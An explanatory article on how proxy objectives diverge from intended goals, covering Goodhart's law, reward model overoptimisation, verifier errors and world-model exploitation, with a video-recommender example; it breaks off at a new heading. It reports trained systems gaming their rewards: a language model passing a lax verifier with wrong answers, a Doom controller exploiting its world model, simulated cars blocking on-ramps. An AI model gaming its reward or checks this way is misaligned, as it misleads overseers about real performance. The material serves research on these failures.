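# How proxy objectives diverge from intended goals when AI systems act on, and learn from, their own deployment

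## What are proxy objectives, world models and closed loops?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that developers train or select an AI system to maximise in place of what they actually want, which is usually hard to measure or write down. For instance, a video service can count the minutes people spend watching, but it cannot directly count how many of those minutes they were later glad to have spent. Proxies tend to match the intended goal fairly well at first, since developers would not choose them otherwise. The match can break down when the system finds ways to increase the proxy without advancing the goal, when it plans with a mistaken model of its surroundings, or when its use changes the people and data it depends on.

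Researchers use the term reward hacking for raising the proxy in a way that harms or fails to serve the intended goal. Model exploitation is preferring one way of acting to another because a learned model wrongly predicts that the first will do better. Performativity is the effect of a deployed prediction or decision rule on the outcomes it concerns. Much of the vocabulary these topics share comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards.

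### States, rewards and horizons

When a video service chooses what to offer a viewer next, for example, the system faces a state at each step, meaning everything about the situation that affects what will happen, such as the viewer's history, the time of day and the device. It takes an action by recommending one video from the catalogue. The viewer reacts, the system receives a reward (always a single number), and a new state follows. The policy, π, is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each state. The dynamics, T, are the rule for how a state and an action lead to the next state. In a video service, they consist mostly of how viewers behave. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards a trajectory.

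Taking the largest reward at every step can make for a poor trajectory, so reinforcement learning judges a policy by its return, a weighted sum of all the rewards still to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The weight γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward keeps 90% of its value if it arrives one step later and 81% if two steps later. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite, even for a task that never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded.

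The choice of γ can decide which action is best, even when the rewards stay the same. For example, if each day is one step, a sensational clip might bring 10 minutes of viewing today and none tomorrow, while a good tutorial brings 6 minutes today and 6 tomorrow. The tutorial's return is 6 + 6γ, which exceeds the clip's 10 when γ is above two-thirds. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples of such a choice between a left and a right branch. In one, the better branch switches from left to right at γ = 0.5. In the other, the left branch is better for very small and very large values of γ and the right branch is better for values in between, so raising γ can change the best choice and then change it back.

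The effective horizon is roughly how many steps ahead an objective counts. The usual formula, which *POMRL* (2022) uses in its analysis of planning, is 1/(1 − γ), because a reward of 1 at every step, for ever, adds up to that return. This gives 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Rewards past the horizon still count, so with γ = 0.9 the first 10 steps carry only about 65% of the total weight. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses a stricter definition, the number of steps that holds all but a chosen share of the weight. If that share is 5%, the horizon for γ = 0.9 is 29 steps.

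### The goal and its stand-ins

The intended goal is what the designers or users want the system to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. For the video service, suppose the goal is for viewers to be glad later that they watched. Theorists represent such a goal by a true reward, R. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats R as a function, unknown to the system, that expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes. The system optimises an approximation of R called the proxy reward, R̂, which for the video service is minutes watched.

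YouTube has been through something close to this invented example. In an undated account of its recommender, the company says it first treated clicks as a sign of satisfaction. In 2011 it recognised that a click did not mean a viewer had really watched. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights, for example, might click on one misleading title after another. It added watch time as a signal in 2012, and views promptly fell by 20%. But people also stay up late watching videos they later regret, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Not every viewer rates every video, so the company trained a model to predict the missing ratings, and it holds back some real ratings to check the predictions.

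None of these measures has been final. In September 2026 the marketing news site PPC Land covered an interview in which Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, said the objective was long-term user value and added that "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value".

YouTube's predictor of survey answers is an example of a reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would rate an output and that serves as the proxy reward. Reward models are central to how companies train chatbots. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as proxy objectives that fill the place of the environment's reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, with the difference that developers learn them from human preferences. In the most common recipe, people compare pairs of answers, and the model gives each answer a score s such that

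P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(a) − s(b)))).

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance that a person prefers answer a, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The scores therefore summarise what particular people chose when they compared particular answers, and treating them as a measure of what is good for users requires a further assumption. Developers also use proxy rewards that don't involve a trained reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers fixed rules, which may check that an answer is correct and in the right format, and scores from a second language model acting as a judge.

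Economists and social scientists described the problem with proxies long before anyone trained a chatbot. Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, found a stable statistical relation between the demand for money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on credit, and within a couple of years the relation had broken down. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that similar relations failed in most developed countries, and that the worst failure almost always involved the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia, he wrote that a statistical regularity collapses once a government relies on it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell warned in the same decade that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more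 people will corrupt both the indicator and the process it monitors. The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the auditing of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Strathern's sentence goes beyond the evidence Goodhart started from, and it doesn't specify how fast or how badly a measure fails. A target and the goal behind it can also move together for a time. YouTube reports that total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos.

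### Predicting what happens next

A reward model scores an outcome. A world model, T̂, predicts which outcome will follow a given action. A system that recommends videos by predicted watch time needs both. T̂ forecasts how long a viewer would stay with each video and whether they would come back tomorrow, and the proxy reward model, R̂, turns the forecast minutes into a score. Developers rarely know the true dynamics, so the system has to estimate them from data, and the estimate is better in situations the data cover well.

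The world model T̂ and the proxy reward R̂ can each be wrong without the other being wrong. A service could measure satisfaction perfectly but mispredict who will be satisfied, which is an error in T̂. It could also predict viewing time accurately when viewing time is the wrong thing to measure, which is an error in R̂. Developers normally collect human comparisons between stretches of behaviour to learn a reward. *RENEW* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to correct the world model and leaves the task's objective unchanged.

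### Open and closed loops

Suppose the video service tests a new policy against last year's viewing records. The test compares the videos the policy would have recommended with what people went on to watch. This is an open loop, because the records are fixed and the policy's outputs have no effect on what comes next. Once the service uses the policy to recommend videos to viewers, the loop closes, because the system's outputs now change the inputs, data or ratings it receives later. Viewers return the next evening with habits that the previous night's recommendations helped form. The new records contain reactions only to videos the service chose to show. Survey answers may also change if people come to judge videos against what they have been seeing.

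YouTube's recommender runs in a closed loop of this kind, since the company says it learns every day from more than 80 billion signals. In the 2026 interview, Beaupré argued that YouTube recommends longer videos because people watching on television want them, and that critics have cause and effect reversed. PPC Land pointed to earlier changes to the home page, which had cut the space for long videos in favour of short ones, and observed that nobody outside the company can separate viewers' demand from product decisions. The same difficulty applies to any system that learns from an audience it has already influenced. Some of these systems reach a point where retraining on the data they produced would not change them, which theorists call performative stability.

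### Three gaps between forecast and goal

A little notation keeps the different errors apart. Fix a policy π, and let J(R,T) be the return that π earns on average under reward R and dynamics T. There are two rewards to consider, the true one R and the proxy R̂. There are three sets of dynamics: the world model T̂, the environment before deployment T₀, and the environment once the policy is in use, Tπ. Developers who choose a policy by its forecast are looking at J(R̂,T̂). The quantity they care about is J(R,Tπ). The difference between the two splits into three parts:

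J(R,Tπ) − J(R̂,T̂)
= [J(R,Tπ) − J(R̂,Tπ)] (wrong reward)
\+ [J(R̂,Tπ) − J(R̂,T₀)] (changed environment)
\+ [J(R̂,T₀) − J(R̂,T̂)] (wrong model)

The identity holds because J(R̂,Tπ) and J(R̂,T₀) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancel. This is true by algebra alone for every policy and every choice of rewards and dynamics, so the identity gives no information about how large any gap will be. R and R̂ must share a unit for the subtraction to be meaningful.

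For the video service, R̂ is the minutes a viewer watches, and R is the minutes they are later glad they watched. We use average minutes per viewer per week instead of a discounted sum to keep the arithmetic short. The numbers are invented.

| Quantity | Meaning | Minutes a week |
|---|---|---|
| J(R̂,T̂) | viewing that the world model forecasts | 100 |
| J(R̂,T₀) | viewing if people kept their old habits | 90 |
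| J(R̂,Tπ) | viewing once the service has changed their habits | 110 |
| J(R,Tπ) | viewing that people are later glad of | 60 |

The wrong-reward gap is 60 − 110 = −50. The changed-environment gap is 110 − 90 = +20, because the recommendations have made viewing more of a habit. The wrong-model gap is 90 − 100 = −10. The three gaps sum to −40, which equals the 60 minutes that people valued minus the forecast of 100.

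The developers see only the forecast of 100 and the 110 in their logs, so the policy appears to have beaten expectations. A short trial on new viewers might give them a fair estimate of the 90. They would have to ask people afterwards to learn about the 60, and the answers would be another proxy, though perhaps a closer one.

Gaps with opposite signs can cancel out. If new habits had added 10 minutes instead of 20, the logs would have shown 100 and the world model would have looked perfect, even though it was wrong about the viewers it was built to describe. All three gaps can also add up to zero. If people watched 160 minutes and were glad of only 100, the gaps would be −60, +70 and −10. The forecast of 100 would then match the true return, even though each viewer spent an hour a week on videos they did not value.

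The size of each gap also depends on the order of subtraction. Suppose people with their old habits would have valued 70 of their 90 minutes. The wrong-reward gap measured before deployment is then −20 rather than −50. The effect of deployment is 60 − 70 = −10 when measured by the true reward, compared with +20 when measured by the proxy. The total is still −40. But the same change in viewers' habits increases minutes watched and reduces minutes valued, so an analyst who reports a "changed environment" effect has to state which reward was used to measure it.

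The identity also describes one policy at a time, but a gap does damage mainly when it differs between policies. If the world model overestimated every policy by 10 minutes, the developers would still pick the same one. But if a rival policy were forecast at 95 minutes, and viewers would in the end value 75 of them, the developers would choose the policy forecast at 100 minutes, and viewers would get 60 minutes they value instead of 75.

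## Why does a proxy that tracks the goal stop tracking it under optimisation?

Optimising a proxy means searching for policies that score highly on it. A policy can score highly because it serves the intended goal or because the proxy overrates it. A comparison of two policies may not include an overrated one, but a search through thousands will probably include a few that the proxy badly overrates, and those are the most likely to score highest.

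### Four mechanisms

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the failures described by Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise them. All four could occur in the video service.

- Regressional Goodhart comes from an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal. The videos with the most minutes watched will include some that played on while the viewer slept.
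- Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system beyond the range in which the correlation held. An hour of viewing may well mean a better evening than ten minutes, but eight hours probably doesn't mean a better one still.
- Causal Goodhart occurs when proxy and goal go together without the first causing the second. Thorough videos tend to be long, but a creator who pads a poor video does not make it thorough.
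- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone games the proxy. Creators who know that the service counts minutes can promise an answer in the title and hold it back until the end.

*Embedded Agency* treats regressional failures as the easiest to deal with, since anyone who knows how noisy a score is can discount the score accordingly. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply as it scales up.

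### The best of a hundred options

The regressional kind can be mild, as a small calculation shows. Let V be an option's value to the user and let the proxy be U = V + X, where X is an error unrelated to V. Suppose V and X both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer picks the option with the highest U out of 100.

The standard deviation of U is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winner's proxy score averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55. Its expected value to the user follows from an identity that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use in their study of reward models. When both means are zero,

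E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The two variances are equal here, so half of the winning score is real value and half is luck.

| Options compared | Expected proxy of the winner | Expected goal of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The gap between proxy and goal widens with every row, but the goal keeps rising. With 100 options, a developer who expected 3.55 would get 1.77 on average, while an option picked at random would average 0. A widening gap is therefore not, by itself, evidence that optimisation has begun to do harm. With a noisier proxy, the goal rises more slowly but still rises. When the error variance is nine times as large, the best of 100 options still has an expected goal of 0.79.

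The result depends on the bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors with heavy tails, whose extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, suppose the chance that the error X exceeds x is 1/x². Among a million options, the largest error is typically around 1,000 and the second largest around 700, while nearly every V lies within 5 of zero. The option with the largest error then wins for almost any value of its V, so its expected value to the user is close to that of a random pick.

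Kwa and colleagues proved a general version for options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises without limit, the expected V of these options falls back to the average V of all options if the error is independent of V and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper bound, their expected V grows without limit.

Independent error can therefore make the goal rise and then fall back towards its starting value, but not below it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which version applies. The strong version requires the error and the goal to be linked in some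 way, as when a video gains extra minutes of watch time by keeping people up too late.

To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues had the chatbot Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short passages and scored them with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were roughly normally distributed. Scores for strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) were more ambiguous. Light tails in the scores suggest light tails in the errors, but the researchers warn that their reassuring theorems assume errors are independent of true value, which is probably not the case in practice.

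### Which proxies are safe under any optimisation?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made no assumption about the shape of the error. Write J_R(π) for the return of policy π under reward R, with the environment held fixed. They call R and R̂ hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

J_R̂(π) < J_R̂(π′) and J_R(π) > J_R(π′).

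The proxy and true rewards are unhackable on a set of policies if the set contains no pair, π and π′, for which switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

In their first example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers the second outcome.

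The robot in this example either cleans a room or leaves it. Policies that mix their actions at random are harder to protect. Suppose the video service has three videos to recommend, with these invented averages:

| Video | Minutes watched (proxy) | Minutes valued (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensational clip | 10 | 5 |
| Tutorial | 6 | 4 |
| Mismatched video | 2 | 0 |

The videos rank in the same order in both columns, so the proxy is safe if the service must always recommend the same video. But a policy that recommends the clip 60% of the time and the mismatched video 40% of the time averages 6.8 minutes watched and 3 valued. Always recommending the tutorial gives 6 watched and 4 valued, so the proxy favours the mixed policy even though it produces fewer valued minutes.

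Skalse and colleagues proved that this is nearly unavoidable. Their result applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof uses visit counts, the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so each reward has one direction of steepest increase in the space of visit counts. Unless the two rewards share that direction, some small change to the counts raises one return and lowers the other, and an open set includes a policy with the changed counts.

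Restricting attention to good policies does not help, because the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy return contains an open set. The set of policies that are almost, but not completely, deterministic also contains one.

If a set of policies is finite and their visit counts do not all lie on one line, then for any true reward there is an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies identically nor scores them all the same. Such a proxy might turn a strict preference into a tie. Skalse and colleagues stated this result for any finite set with at least two different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which proves a parallel theorem for world models, corrects the condition to the one given here. Along a line, a return can only rise, fall or stay constant, so a proxy must reproduce the true ranking, reverse it or score all the policies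 the same. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy that scores them differently must either match the true ranking or reverse it.

These theorems prove that a misranked pair exists. They do not show that training will ever move from the better policy to the worse one, and the pair counts even if the true returns differ by a billionth. The definition of hackability also covers harmless cases. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though nobody expects training to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that experiments have to establish how often hacking happens and how much damage it does.

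### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in 2022. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels, keeping the rest for testing. Finally, they optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

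They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the optimised policy π had moved from the initial policy π₀ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over answers y drawn from π.

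This is zero when the policies are the same and grows as π favours answers that π₀ rarely gives. With d = √KL, the gold score, measured from its starting value, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α governs the early gains and β governs the later losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose that formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, once the proxy had more than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at about the same KL.

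Normally distributed noise alone would have kept the gold score rising, so something else must have made it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, as the language model moved towards answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They expected no adversarial effects from models as weak as theirs and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. The gold model also stood in for human raters, so the experiment left out any mismatch between what raters choose and what they want.

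Later work has found the same rise and fall, but more than one formula fits it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The curve fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

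Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their model, where the true rewards of the possible answers are normal draws with standard deviation σ, the gain over the initial policy is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Because of the logarithm, adding data improves results slowly. If the gain grows as √(log M), doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons takes about a trillion. Raising K much beyond log M adds little except a risk of overoptimisation. The table of options above follows the same square-root pattern, since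 the best of N normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log N).

### Why the goal rises first and falls later

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation that doesn't depend on noise. The visit counts of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, and for any reward at least one corner is optimal. Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, the true return rises at first. When the path hits a face of the polytope, it turns to follow the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and that new direction may lower the true return.

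The three videos are enough to show this. Suppose the minutes watched are still 10, 6 and 2, but viewers value only 2 minutes of the clip, 5 of the tutorial and none of the mismatched video. The service starts by recommending each a third of the time. The angle between the two rewards is about 67 degrees.

| Stage | Clip | Tutorial | Mismatched | Minutes watched | Minutes valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
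| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6.00 | 2.33 |
| Turn | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 8.67 | 3.00 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 2.00 |

At first, training shifts recommendations from the mismatched video to the clip, which helps viewers a little. Once the mismatched video is no longer recommended, the only way to gain more minutes is to shift recommendations from the tutorial to the clip. The proxy and the viewers are the same as before, but training has already made all the changes that increase both rewards.

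Karwowski and colleagues looked for such drops in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated tasks, with proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rewards were randomly generated, so proxies that people choose with care, or that others try to game, could do better or worse.

They also derived a rule for stopping in time. Given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, training stops as soon as some reward within that angle of the proxy might start to fall. The rule prevented every drop in their tests, but it was so cautious that it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the point where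 the proxy fails in advance for general-purpose AI, and that developers should therefore accept a principled limit on optimisation. They also suggest that a strong Goodhart failure is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation. The simulations support that suggestion less well than the worry about not knowing where to stop, because the true reward never started to fall in most runs.

### Staying close to a reference policy

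If a proxy works for ordinary behaviour and fails for unusual behaviour, developers can try to keep the system's behaviour ordinary. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by comparison with a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving or a chatbot before reward training. A proxy is correlated if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy.

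Unlike Skalse's definition, this one requires more than a misranked pair of policies. A fall from a peak is not enough either, because the final policy must do worse than the starting one. In the example above, minutes watched and minutes valued have a correlation of 0.40 under the starting policy. The final policy counts as reward hacking because viewers value 2 minutes, down from 2.33 at the start. If they had ended at 2.5, the drop from the peak of 3 would not have counted as reward hacking.

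Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the true return. Let ΔR be the change in average true reward from the base policy and ΔR̂ the change in average proxy reward, and let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

ΔR/σ ≥ (1/r) × [ΔR̂/σ̂ − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. For the policy at the turn, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.35 valued minutes, and the actual gain is 0.67. For the policy that always recommends the clip, it guarantees no gain. Subtracting a penalty based on χ² from the proxy should therefore keep training in the region where proxy gains are real, if developers have a fair estimate of r.

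Chatbot developers already use a penalty of this general kind. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard objective, in which training maximises the average proxy reward minus a weighted KL divergence from a reference model. This penalty compares the action probabilities of the two policies, so it can miss a slow drift. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a controller that doses insulin for simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy that overweights the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states would reflect the change in glucose.

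The table gives the true reward from their experiments comparing the two approaches on three simulated tasks. Figures closer to zero are better, and those for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
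| Proxy, χ² penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while everyone behind them waited. Both penalties prevented this. The penalty on visits helped most in the glucose task, where the action penalty did not improve on the base policy. In the pandemic task, a large shortfall remained with either penalty. These results are for the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers could pick because they knew the true reward. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they differ once the system holds long conversations or uses tools.

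The KL penalty can also fail if the proxy reward has heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues proved that some policy then earns an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference model stays arbitrarily close to zero. This policy behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. They could not reproduce this with Starling. They searched for text with an unusually high score, and calculated that producing the best example 1% of the time would require 13.35 units of KL and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, because it limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

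### When the proxy accepts wrong answers

In mathematics and programming, the proxy is often a verifier, which automatically compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. Wang and colleagues note that people often assume such checks resist reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses the effects of training with a fixed verifier that accepts some wrong answers.

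Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the hacked share, meaning the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the model is correct with probability p(1 − q). Training raises p, and q can rise along with it. If p goes from 50% to 80% while q goes from 20% to 60%, then the reward has gone up by more than half and correct answers have fallen from 40% to 32%. In general, correctness falls whenever

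p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

Moya and colleagues trace the growth of q to two effects. First, the verifier rewards a wrong accepted answer the same as a correct one, so training reinforces hacks in proportion to how common they already are. Second, an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour hacks even more, if hacks resemble correct answers in the right ways. This second effect can also work against hacks, and when it is strong enough, the hacked share shrinks. In one set of simulations, a model that began with a hacked share of 10% improved on both reward and correctness. When the share began at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

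The training record need not reveal that some accepted answers are wrong. It would contain the same prompts, answers and verdicts if every accepted answer were correct. Moya and colleagues use this to prove that no monitor relying on that record alone can tell the two situations apart.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made the shortcut easy to find, since 30% of the examples in the model's earlier training already used it, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't indicate how often it occurs elsewhere. When the researchers checked accepted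 answers for correctness and adjusted the training updates to make confirmed hacks less likely, the model reached 97.2% correct with every accepted answer checked and 95.2% with about a quarter checked.

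## What happens when a system plans with a world model that is partly wrong?

A policy can train inside a world model instead of the real environment, but any error in the model then becomes part of the environment it trains in. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports this problem in a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room, and the player scores one point for each time step survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained a model on them to predict a compressed version of the next frame and whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model.

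In early experiments, training produced controllers whose movements kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber called this "cheating the world model" and tried to prevent it by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's predictions more random.

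| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player who moves at random averages 210 in the real game, so the controllers trained in the two lowest-temperature models had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the player did, so almost any policy would have scored near the maximum. At higher temperatures, tricks that depended on a quirk of the model stopped working reliably. But too much randomness made the simulated game harder than the real one, and at 1.30 the controller played more safely and scored lower. Ha and Schmidhuber could tell that 1.15 was the best setting because they could test each controller in the real game.

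### How training finds the errors

Suppose the video service trains its world model on last year's records. They cover many ordinary evenings but hardly any when the service offered someone ten episodes of one series in a row. The model has to extrapolate for those evenings, and its forecast of viewing time may be too low or too high.

Training steers away from marathons if the forecast is too low. If the forecast is too high, a policy that offers marathons slightly more often gets a higher forecast, so training keeps pushing the policy to offer more of them. The finished policy may offer marathons most evenings, although the world model had almost no data on them and overestimates their appeal. Training does not reveal the mistake, because the forecast is the only result it uses. This is the same selection effect as in the best-of-100 calculation, except that the error is in the world model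 instead of the reward.

Errors also build up as a world model predicts further ahead. The model predicts one step, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next, producing an imagined trajectory called a rollout. If the model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, a 10-step rollout is free of errors about 90% of the time, and a 100-step rollout only about 37%.

Some training methods find the model's errors faster than others. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that gradient-based methods, which use the model's internal structure to work out how to change the policy, can be very efficient but are also more vulnerable to the model's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber, whose earlier paper has the same title, suspected a similar weakness in their own design, in which the controller received the model's hidden state as an input. They compared this to giving a player access to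 the game engine's memory.

### Objective mismatch

Developers usually train a world model to make accurate predictions. Given recorded transitions from a state s and action a to a next state s′, training maximises the sum of

log T̂(s′ | s, a),

the log-likelihood of what happened. The policy, however, is trained to maximise its return. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its name: the model's training objective takes no account of which predictions the policy will depend on.

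Accuracy is still a reasonable target, for a reason that Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out. Hold the reward fixed and write J_T(π) for the return of policy π under dynamics T. Then

|J_T̂(π) − J_T(π)| ≤ [√2 γR_max/(1 − γ)²] × (√m + 2√p).

R_max is the largest possible reward. The model's error, m, is averaged over the situations that the data-collecting policy encountered, and p is the greatest distance between that policy and π in any state. Both m and p are KL divergences. Better predictions reduce m but do not change p, and a policy that improves a lot on the old one must usually act differently from it. The factor in front also grows roughly with the square of the effective horizon, so it is about a hundred times larger at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9.

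Lambert and colleagues measured how closely a model's accuracy correlates with the reward a controller earns when using it. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running animal, and tested a controller with each one. Controllers tended to earn more reward with models that had a higher likelihood on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data covering the whole range of states.

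Researchers searched for a model that predicts well but leads to poor control. They started with a cart-and-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood, the measure of predictive accuracy. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. A test of predictive accuracy would therefore not catch this model. The experiment cannot show how often such models turn up in ordinary training, which does not search for them.

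One remedy is to give more weight to the transitions that matter for the task. When Lambert and colleagues did this for the cart, the controller learned from less data, but they had to know the best trajectory in advance. If the training data stayed too close to that trajectory, performance dropped because the model failed after small deviations. Wei and colleagues found 46 papers that propose remedies. The most common approach is to judge a model by whether it leads to the right estimates of future reward, without requiring it to predict every detail of the next state correctly.

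### When a model ranks policies in the wrong order

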